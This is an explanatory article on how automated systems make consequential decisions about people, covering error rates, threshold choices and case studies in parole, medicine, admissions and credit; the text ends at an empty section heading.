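# Governance of AI systems that make consequential decisions

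## What an automated decision is

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, hospitals use them to pick out patients who need early attention, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend. A decision is consequential when it materially affects a person's liberty, health, education, money, work or housing. Definitions generally include software that only assists a human decision-maker. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) includes both automated processes that produce a decision directly and those that produce information on which a person wholly or partly bases a decision. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) covers systems that replace or augment human decisions.

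A system usually involves two organisations. The developer builds or supplies it, and the deployer, such as a bank, hospital or parole board, uses it on people.

### From records to action

In a parole case, for example, a board decides whether to release a prisoner early under supervision. The prison and the courts hold records on the prisoner's age, offences, earlier sentences and conduct. The developer has chosen an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest within two years, and has collected past cases in which both the records and the outcome are known. The developer uses these cases to fit a model, a formula that turns records into an estimate, by adjusting it until its estimates match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model gives this prisoner a risk score of 34%. The deployer has set a threshold of 25%, the score at which a person's treatment changes, so the file reaches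 the board labelled "high risk". The board then refuses release, grants it or grants it with conditions, and its members may study the label closely or hardly at all.

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates much the same stages and adds the organisation's own policy. The organisation has to decide which cases get a score, how many risk levels there are, and what an official may do at each level.

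The choice of outcome matters because a model can predict a substitute accurately and still be wrong about what the decision maker cares about. A parole board cares about crime, but its data record arrests. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the police may be selective about whom they arrest (*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan). *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) found such substitutions in deployed systems. One health programme predicted a patient's costs instead of medical need, and a child-welfare tool predicted foster placement or repeated referrals instead of maltreatment.

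A decision requires choosing an action, not just making a prediction. Officials who see a 34% risk of arrest could refuse parole, require closer supervision, or help the person find housing. Raji and colleagues argue that a score can change an outcome only through the action somebody takes on it. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella because everyone knows what an umbrella does, but the effect of an extra hour of advising on a struggling student is less certain. The student most likely to drop out may not be the one whom advising would help most, so a college that ranks students by risk may help different people than one that ranks them by expected benefit.

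Systems differ, too, in how much they leave to a person:

- **Deciding.** At some European borders an electronic gate checks a passport and lets the traveller through, with no officer involved. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) gives this as a fully automated case.
- **Recommending.** The software flags a traveller as suspicious and an immigration officer decides, partly on the strength of the flag. A bank employee who reads a credit assessment before approving a loan is in the same position, in an example from *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).
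- **Screening out.** Hiring software sorts résumés and passes some of them to a recruiter. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) models this as a yes-or-no function that settles who reaches human review at all.

When software screens out a job applicant, its output is the decision for that applicant. This is easy to mistake for a recommendation because a recruiter makes the final choice, but the recruiter chooses only among the applicants who got through.

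### Kinds of software

The simplest systems apply written rules, such as an income limit for a benefit. They are consistent but can be badly rigid. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who, when filling in a form for a state-provided caregiver, recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

A fixed point score is a little more elaborate. The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use for people awaiting trial, estimates, among other things, whether a person will miss a court hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for that estimate. A pending charge adds 1, any previous conviction adds 1, one missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 (two or more add 4), and an older missed hearing adds 1. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed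 hearing has 4 points out of a possible 7, which converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A defence lawyer can check this on paper. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a locally written table then matches scores to release conditions, and the judge keeps discretion. Expert panels wrote some point scores, while others are derived from data. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a method for finding the best small set of whole-number points.

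Machine-learned models need not be simple enough for a person to calculate by hand. *Classification*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, describes the ideal risk score as a lookup table that shows how often the outcome occurs among people with each combination of records. No dataset contains enough people to fill in such a table, so a learning algorithm approximates it. Some models instead imitate past human judgments. An essay-grading model, for example, may match teachers' marks fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the essay makes sense.

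Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text, can take in a file of letters and reports and return a summary or a recommendation. A user can ask one for a percentage risk, but that number is generated in the same way as the rest of the text, and only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether it is accurate. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. In lending, an agent could fetch a credit file, write to the applicant for a missing payslip, assess the reply and enter a refusal. A bank employee might review the refusal, but the agent would already have made several smaller choices that led to it.

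### Counting the errors

Suppose a parole system scores 1,000 prisoners, of whom 300 would reoffend if released. The system flags 300 prisoners as high risk, of whom 180 would reoffend and 120 would not.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 580 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, here 120 of 700, or 17%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, here 120 of 300, or 40%. A third measure is the share of flags that are correct, here 60%, because 180 of the 300 flagged prisoners would reoffend.

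These figures are easy to confuse. The 120 people wrongly flagged are 17% of everyone who would have stayed out of trouble and 40% of everyone flagged. A developer will prefer to cite the first figure, and a defence lawyer the second. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system is right about 760 people in 1,000, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 700. *Classification* notes that the "positive" result is usually the good one in hiring but the bad one in predicting loan defaults, so the meanings of false positive and false negative are swapped.

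The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 30%. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be right. If only 100 of the 1,000 prisoners would reoffend and both error rates stayed the same, the system would catch 60 of them and wrongly flag about 154 of the other 900, so only 28% of its flags would be right. The same arithmetic applies wherever two groups have different base rates.

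A system is calibrated if about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. Calibration describes the whole group of people who receive a particular score, and *Classification* cautions against reading it as a fact about one individual. It is also a weak requirement. If 300 of the 1,000 prisoners had the outcome, a system that gave every prisoner a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell higher-risk prisoners from lower-risk ones.

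The table includes what every prisoner would do if released, but in reality nobody finds out for those who stay in prison. So a parole board can count how many of the people it released reoffended, but it can't directly count how many it held needlessly.

### The threshold is a value judgment

Let *p* be the probability that a prisoner would reoffend, and suppose that a flag means refusal. Refusal is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. Release is a mistake with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. Refusal is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

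*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) credits the first derivation of this threshold to two medical researchers, Pauker and Kassirer, in 1975. Elkan derived it for machine learning in 2001. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful release counts three times as much as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If a miss counts half as much as a false alarm, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) assumes in a study of donor kidneys, the threshold is two-thirds. With the same record and the same model, the prisoner with a score of 34% is above a 25% threshold and below a 50% threshold.

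So someone has to decide how bad each error is, and that can't be determined from data on reoffending. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) describes the relative weight of the errors as a policy choice that stakeholders make and developers then build into the algorithm. Sometimes nobody makes this choice knowingly. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) notes that the usual software for logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, treats both errors as equally bad unless the analyst intervenes. The relative weight can also be calculated from an existing threshold. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs once a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer passes 1.66%. In the formula, that corresponds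 to treating a missed case as about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Philadelphia's probation and parole department counted a killing or attempted killing by someone under its supervision as ten times as serious as needlessly imprisoning a person. In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) calculated that this ratio implies a threshold of 1/11, about 9%, and assessed a published forecasting model against it. Among the 30,000 people in the data used to build the model, 322 committed or attempted a killing. The model correctly flagged 137 of them, missed 185 and wrongly flagged 1,764 other people. Counting each needless imprisonment as 1 and each missed case as 10, the model's errors total 3,614, compared with 3,220 for flagging nobody. Seed did not recommend releasing everyone, and suggested that the ratio of ten might be too low. At a ratio of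 about fifteen, the model's total equals the total for flagging nobody.

Other evidence supports a higher threshold. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This result concerns detention before trial and does not transfer directly to people already convicted, but it shows that considering what the detained person loses can greatly change which threshold is defensible.

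The formula needs calibrated scores, since a 25% threshold means little if people scored at 25% reoffend half the time. It also treats each case separately. A university with 500 places instead admits the top 500 applicants, so its threshold is the score of the last applicant admitted. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) therefore distinguishes between independent decisions and decisions about a fixed number of places. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) observes that many practitioners choose a threshold on predictive performance alone, and such a threshold does not adjust when an organisation's capacity to act changes.

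Dominitz and Manski point out that when a model is correct, its developer can hand over the probabilities and let the deployer choose the threshold without making decisions worse. This no longer holds in general if the model is flawed, and the textbook threshold may then be the wrong one. A deployer who buys a score therefore needs to know how the model fails before setting the threshold.

### What governance covers

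Governance of these systems has four parts. Law determines which decisions create legal duties and what the people affected can demand afterwards. Internal procedure sets who chooses which outcome to predict and where to put the threshold, who may overrule a score, and who approves an update. Technical tests measure error rates and calibration. Auditors, regulators, courts, researchers and journalists provide outside scrutiny.

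The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that testing an algorithm is enough. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people, and that any assessment of harm has to include the organisation and its politics. The textbook chapter on legitimacy reaches a similar conclusion from administrative history. Bureaucracies began to give reasons, keep records and provide channels for complaint because individual officials were inconsistent and sometimes biased. Software can unintentionally remove those protections and leave a decision that no identifiable person seems to have made. Secrecy makes this worse. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* cites an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third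 party's protected intellectual property.

Systems unrelated to parole follow the same steps from data to action. A security agent on a computer network may estimate that an intruder controls a machine and disconnect it. If the machine holds a hospital's records, a false positive can harm patients. Software on a satellite may estimate the chance of a collision and fire a thruster if it exceeds a threshold. Because the network can span a dozen countries and the satellite passes over most of them, it is much less clear than in a parole case which authority should check the system beforehand and who is responsible for a wrong move. Operators can also change the software remotely after approval, and a self-improving system could alter its own code, so the original tests may no longer apply.

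## Where automated decisions are in use

Organisations give the output of these systems very different weight. A psychologist in a Catalan prison considers a risk level alongside interviews and reports. In Louisiana, a risk level can prevent a prisoner from ever meeting the parole board.

### Parole and prison

Louisiana rates its prisoners' risk with TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), which the state corrections department has used since 2018. Sociologist Ed Shihadeh and lawyer Keith Nordyke of Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. It replaced a 13-question form that, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk. Shihadeh said the parole board could do little with such ratings, so almost nobody got out. TIGER drew on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000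 people released from Louisiana prisons, and it placed most prisoners towards the low-risk end. Parole officers used the scores to decide whom to supervise closely and whom to check on occasionally. Nordyke told ProPublica that prisons would give the highest-risk people extensive counselling, therapy and job training.

A high risk rating was supposed to bring a Louisiana prisoner more help, but since August 2024 it has ruled out parole. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions for release: a low-risk rating from an approved instrument, 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release programming where the prison offers it, drug treatment where applicable, and a course in literacy, basic education or job skills (a high school equivalency certificate also counts). About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners,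 had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica reported on the law in April 2025, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told its reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

Most of what goes into the score is fixed: the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nothing a prisoner does in custody to reform counts. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, he learned by letter that his moderate rating made him ineligible for parole. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. A board member asked him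 whether the score might be wrong, Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. Before 2024 the board could release someone despite a moderate score, as it did with Allen, but it no longer can. His success doesn't show that the score is inaccurate, since most people rated moderate may well stay out of trouble.

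State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that hopeless applications were crowding out those from the prisoners who most deserved release. The board's annual reports show that it heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens his argument but does not quite refute it, because the figure leaves out cases still waiting to be heard.

The average number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The algorithm may not explain the whole fall, because the same reforms required every member of a panel to agree, where a majority had been enough for some crimes, and lengthened the required period of good conduct from one year to three. Governor Jeff Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members. The board's director, Francis Abbott, told ProPublica that paroles fell because a 2017 law had made many nonviolent prisoners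 eligible and most of them had already left.

The board's figures roughly separate these causes. In the two years before Landry took office in January 2024, it held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people, or 48%. In his first two years it held 714 hearings and paroled 185, or 26%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, so the drop in hearings explains most of the fall in paroles, and harsher decisions explain the rest. The risk score can have caused only the drop in hearings, since removing riskier prisoners beforehand should, if anything, raise the parole rate among those who remain. How much of that drop it caused is uncertain. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024, roughly 16 a month, when it had earlier been holding about 74 a month. That count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date.

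The developers' own claims have the same problem. LSU linked TIGER to a fall in the prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to fewer than 27,000 in 2021, and to annual savings of more than $150 million. But the 2017 law also increased releases during those years.

California's Static Risk Assessment uses age, gender, convictions and violations of earlier sentences or supervision to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. The regulation, which *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces, converts the result to a number from 1 to 5. A 1 is low risk and a 2 is moderate, while 3, 4 and 5 are all high risk but for different kinds of crime (drug, property and violent offences respectively).

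Spain has two instruments. Most of the country uses the Risk Factor Table (TVR, from its Spanish initials) to help decide on temporary release, the short leave that prepares prisoners for life outside. The government commissioned it after a prisoner who had absconded on leave took part in a notorious triple murder. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) traced the formula to a 1993 study of nearly 1,500 inmates. Staff score ten factors from 0 to 3, among them foreign nationality, drug dependency, earlier offences and the distance between the prison and the place of leave. The formula weights the scores and converts them into a percentage, with 40% or more counted as high risk. Miguel Clemente, the psychologist who led the research, says that his team proposed a more lenient scale but that the prison administration wanted fewer people out.

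A prisoner from outside the EU with no ties to Spain gets the maximum risk score, regardless of the other nine factors. The original sample had 83 such people and only 62 women. The administration has never updated the formula.

Officially, the TVR is one tool among several. A treatment board of prison staff makes a recommendation and must give special reasons if it departs from the score. Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who attends these meetings without a vote, told Civio that the score often serves to make a decision the board has already made look scientific. Civio found 250 rulings from 2024 in which provincial courts cited the TVR. The court relied on the result in 206 of them, and in 37 of those it overruled the treatment board. Some judges refused leave to prisoners with a "normal" score, calling the risk unacceptable. Civio's search couldn't find rulings where the judge ignored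 the TVR, so these figures don't show how often courts rely on it across all cases. Still, judges who have never worked with the prisoner appear to give the score more weight than the staff who produced it do.

Catalonia runs its own prisons and has used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). Twenty are fixed, such as the age at which criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as level of education. A logistic regression estimates the risk that the person will return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release, and two thresholds divide the results into low, medium and high risk. Staff use the risk level to plan rehabilitation and to prepare evaluations that judges consider when they rule on parole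 or on how strict the imprisonment should be.

This appears to answer the main objection to TIGER, since a Catalan prisoner can improve more than half of the inputs. But the current model doesn't guarantee that improving them lowers the score. Singh and Castillo built alternative models with that guarantee, which they present as a correction to the model in use. They also assembled records of about 17,500 releases, 17 times the roughly 1,000 that RisCanvi was built on.

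When AlgorithmWatch published *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators used RisCanvi every day. They are supposed to interview each inmate every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for most inmates. Staff can disagree with the algorithm's result, but AlgorithmWatch reported that their evaluation matches it in the great majority of cases. The match rate alone can't show whether this is because the model is good, because staff defer to it, or because staff have already formed a view when they fill in the 43 answers.

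Critics object to some of RisCanvi's questions. Civio cites a University of Valencia report that found items on low intellectual capacity, a very active sex life and a poor opinion of the government. Assessments of the whole system also differ. The Catalan justice department told the newspaper Ara that an audit the department had commissioned found a "robust predictive capacity". According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an external audit based on reverse engineering, found that RisCanvi falls short of the required standards of reliability and fairness.

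*New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) sets out the Michigan corrections department's plan to pilot a new classification tool at selected men's prisons from 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, helped to develop it. The tool predicts future violence and helps to place people in one of four security levels, and it can draw on new data continuously instead of waiting for a scheduled review. The department gave rising violence as its reason; assaults on staff in American prisons rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024. It expects the tool to predict violence about 30% more accurately. The Ukrainian-language site bzh.life, drawing on reporting by Futurism, noted that the department had not explained how it calculated that figure, or whether the algorithm would decide placements or only recommend them.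 People at lower security levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education, which parole boards tend to consider later.

Prisons in England and Wales have had a comparable tool since 2019. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes software that uses age and past behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. Staff use the estimate, along with other information, to decide which prisoners to support first.

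British use of AI in early release is mostly clerical. Justice Transcribe records, transcribes and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. More than 12,000 officers have it, and it summarised over 1.5 million meetings in about its first year. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) links such technology to the government's early release programme. Although a transcription tool produces no risk score, an official may later read its summary, so a mistake in the summary can affect a decision that no one treats as automated.

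Prison staff had to consult more than 500 pages of guidance to calculate release dates, according to a government notice of November 2025, *Deputy Prime Minister announces new measures to bear down on releases*, which promised up to £10 million for AI and other technology. Prisons had released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, citing The Guardian, reported a trial at Wandsworth prison in London in which chatbots would check paper files, match aliases and calculate release dates. By April 2026, mistaken releases had fallen by 32% on the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*. The government had also added manual checks and a telephone line between prisons and courts, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from AI.

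People who have been through parole rarely have a say in these systems. Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, surveyed 31 of them by post. The respondents wanted tools that would document what they had done in prison in a form the board would believe, and explain in familiar terms the psychological concepts that commissioners expected them to discuss. They did not ask for better predictions. The sample is small and came through reentry organisations, but these requests address information that TIGER leaves out.

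### Diagnosis and treatment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025 and has kept growing. Roughly three-quarters are for radiology. These devices typically mark a suspicious area on a scan or move an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the image. The list covers devices that companies may sell, whether or not hospitals use them.

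In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's retinas. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the pictures. The case for using it is that many people with diabetes never get to a specialist for a yearly examination. But if the result is negative, no expert will look at the case, much as when screening software rejects a job applicant. Poor photographs are another problem. When nurses in Thai clinics tried similar software from Google, it rejected about a fifth of the images as unreadable, and those patients had to make a separate trip to a specialist.

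In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic questions patients with chronic conditions and renews their existing prescriptions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as strong painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can act alone and escalates uncertain cases. Supporters say it could help patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a routine appointment. Doctors' groups worry that automating renewals removes a chance for physicians to notice changes in a patient's health.

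Insurers use AI when a doctor asks them to approve a treatment in advance. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began a pilot in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for selected procedures, including some knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. Software may speed up an approval, but a qualified clinician has to make any refusal. The government aims to cut spending on treatment of little value. Critics object that the pilot pays contractors a share of the money their reviews save. That gives a contractor a reason to refuse more often, whatever the software recommends, and the clinician who signs the refusal works for the same contractor.

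### University admissions

Most French school leavers who want a place in higher education apply through Parcoursup, a national platform that opened in 2018. It combines two separate processes, although people often call it an algorithm. In the first, a committee for each course ranks its applicants. Popular courses receive thousands of files, so many committees use a spreadsheet tool to average school marks, with weights the committee chooses, and then examine some files by hand. Selective courses can reject applicants outright, but ordinary university courses have to accept them as long as there is room.

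The national platform then adjusts the order of each list to meet quotas for scholarship holders and, on some courses, for local applicants. It offers places to the highest-ranked applicants and passes a place to the next person whenever somebody declines. The ministry publishes the code for this process, which leaves no room for discretion, but an applicant's outcome depends mostly on the committees' rankings. Students' unions have complained for years that they can't see the local formulas.

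The platform's supporters can point out that the previous system used lotteries to choose among equally placed applicants for some oversubscribed courses, a practice that had become a national scandal by 2017. A ranking by marks at least gives applicants a reason for the decision, but it also makes small differences in marking between schools matter much more than they did in a lottery.

American universities have started to use AI on the written part of applications. Until 2025, two people at Virginia Tech scored each applicant's short essays. Since the 2025–26 admissions round, one person and one AI model have scored them, and a second person reads an essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university trained the model on earlier essays and the scores its readers had given them. Admissions staff still make the final decision.

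At Virginia Tech, one person and an AI model assess application essays, and a second person steps in only when the two disagree. The university had more than 57,000 applicants for about 7,000 places, and expected the change to save at least 8,000 hours of reading and bring decisions forward by about a month. It also argued that software doesn't get tired. This arrangement is more cautious than leaving the job entirely to software, but if the first reader and the model both undervalue an unusual essay, perhaps because the model was trained on the judgments of similar readers, nobody takes another look. Some applicants also object to software assessing essays they wrote for a person.

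### Credit

Lenders have used point scores for decades. The best-known American one, the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850. Its developer publishes the approximate weights: payment history counts for 35%, the amount owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of types of credit for 10% each. The company that calculates the score does not lend money. Each bank sets its own cut-off, below which it may refuse applicants automatically, and also considers other facts, including income, which the score leaves out. In Germany, lenders followed one agency's score so closely that a dispute over who had made the decision reached the EU's highest court.

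Machine-learned underwriting replaces the short formula with a model that uses many more facts. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks, considers education and employment along with the credit file. It says this lets banks approve people they would reject using a conventional score. By 2025 it was reporting that more than 90% of its loans went from first enquiry to payment without involving any of its employees. That figure covers only loans that were made, so it does not show how many refused applicants reached a person. Consumer groups have objected to the use of education because where a person studied can be a proxy for race or family wealth.

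In much of Africa and Asia, most people had no credit file. Kenya's M-Shwari started in 2012 as a joint service of the phone company Safaricom and a commercial bank. A customer applies by phone, and the system sets a credit limit from records of calls, airtime purchases and mobile money. The money arrives within minutes. Such small loans are possible only with automation, because having a loan officer assess them would cost too much. At launch the fee was 7.5% for 30 days, or about 90% a year. Apps such as Tala and Branch then asked for access to data on the phone, including the text messages that confirm payments. China's MYbank advertises its small-business loans as taking three minutes to apply for and one second to approve, with no human involvement.

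Lenders that assess borrowers using phone data have reached many millions of people whom banks ignored. Critics reply that a loan can be easy to get and still be bad for the borrower, and Kenyan credit bureaus have listed people as defaulters over trivial amounts. Borrowers also have no obvious way to respond when their limit falls because of a change in calling patterns, whereas someone who learns that late payments lower a FICO score can pay on time.

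### How far each output binds

| Field and country | System | Effect of the output | Adopters' reason | Critics' objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, Louisiana | TIGER | Screens out | Too many weak applications | Ignores progress made in prison |
| Temporary release, most of Spain | TVR | Recommends; courts often follow it | Objective criteria after a notorious crime | Old data; maximum risk for foreigners without ties |
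| Parole, Catalonia | RisCanvi | Recommends | Structured assessment for staff and judges | Intrusive questions; doubtful reliability |
| Prison placement, Michigan | Recidiviz pilot | Not yet clear | Violence in prisons | Unexplained accuracy figure |
| Release dates, UK | AI file checks and calculation | Recommends a date | Mistaken releases | Benefit hard to separate from other checks |
| Eye screening, US | LumineticsCore | Decides on referral | Patients who never see a specialist | No expert sees a negative case |
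| Prescription renewal, Utah | Doctronic pilot | Decides routine renewals | Delays in getting medicine | Fewer chances to notice a change |
| Treatment approval, US | Medicare pilot | Recommends; a clinician must refuse | Spending on low-value care | Contractors gain from refusals |
| Admissions, France | Parcoursup | Recommends a ranking, then decides the order of offers | Replaced a lottery | Hidden local formulas |
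| Admissions, US | Virginia Tech essay scoring | Recommends one of two scores | Reading time and consistency | Shared blind spots go unnoticed |
| Credit, US | FICO score and machine-learned models | Screens out or decides, depending on the lender | Cost, speed and wider approval | Education can stand in for race or wealth |
| Credit, Kenya and China | M-Shwari, MYbank | Decides | Loans too small to assess by hand | Expensive debt; scores hard to influence |

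## How accurate the systems are and how they go wrong

People used statistics to predict who would break parole long before they had computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board and picked 21 facts about each prisoner, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Burgess scored each fact 1 if it was favourable and 0 if it was not, then added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

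Burgess also compared this method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men who had come before the board. The method predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports how often each kind of prediction was right:

| | Predictions of success | Predictions of violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
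| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Simply adding up the points was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist. It also gave a prediction for every man, including the hard cases, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later research mostly agrees. Recht cites two reviews of comparisons between experts and formulas across many fields. In the first, which covered 136 comparisons, the formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the expert was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In the second, which covered 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the formula and 10% favoured the expert.

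### Why a formula tends to win

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers score the contest. Take all the prisoners who have the same record, let *q* be the share of them who reoffend, and let *p* be the prediction they all get. One common measure of error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for someone who reoffends and 0 for someone who doesn't. The average error for the group is then:

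*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

When everyone in a group is given the same predicted chance of reoffending, the average squared error is smallest if that prediction equals the group's actual rate. If 30% reoffend, predicting 30% for everyone gives an error of 0.21, and predicting 50% gives 0.25. A formula fitted to thousands of past cases will usually estimate the group's rate better than a person who remembers a few dozen.

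An expert can still beat a formula by noticing something that the record leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started this debate, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl answered that researchers can count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and should ignore the experts if the formula still does better. Recht accepts this for questions with a few possible answers and data that a computer can read. But this reasoning holds only if the average is all that matters, and a prisoner has good reason to care more about their own case.

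The advantage of algorithms over people also depends on how the test is run. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that people with no training predicted reoffending about as well as commercial software. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was largest when participants were not told after each case whether they had been right, and parole boards and judges rarely get such quick feedback.

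### Judges and bail

Officials are also inconsistent. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) gives examples, including a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a pretrial release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, although chance largely determined which judge a defendant got.

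Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in judges' leniency to test an algorithm. They could not simply compare its decisions with the judges' because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But if a lenient judge releases 85 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 60, researchers know how the lenient judge's 85 behaved. They can have the algorithm choose the 25 it rates riskiest to jail hypothetically, then compare the record of the remaining 60 with that of the strict judge's 60. The algorithm only removes people from the released group, so researchers never have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved.

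Compared with the judges' decisions, the algorithm could, in simulations, cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. It also did better on other outcomes that a judge might care about, such as violent crime. These gains assume that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking, which they don't have to do.

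In November 2019, New York introduced a new release tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre had helped to build. The old tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for about 84% of both groups. The city chose the new thresholds by estimating how far releases could rise without more people missing court. Judges still made the final decision. Another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

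Most American courts and prisons have not had such good tools. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a review of 19 risk instruments that found their accuracy moderate at best. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame careless construction, and point out that agencies often can't check the tools they buy from vendors. Their role in New York gives them a stake in this argument, but the bail results suggest that a well-built tool can outperform the judges it is meant to help.

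### Diagnosis in simulated consultations

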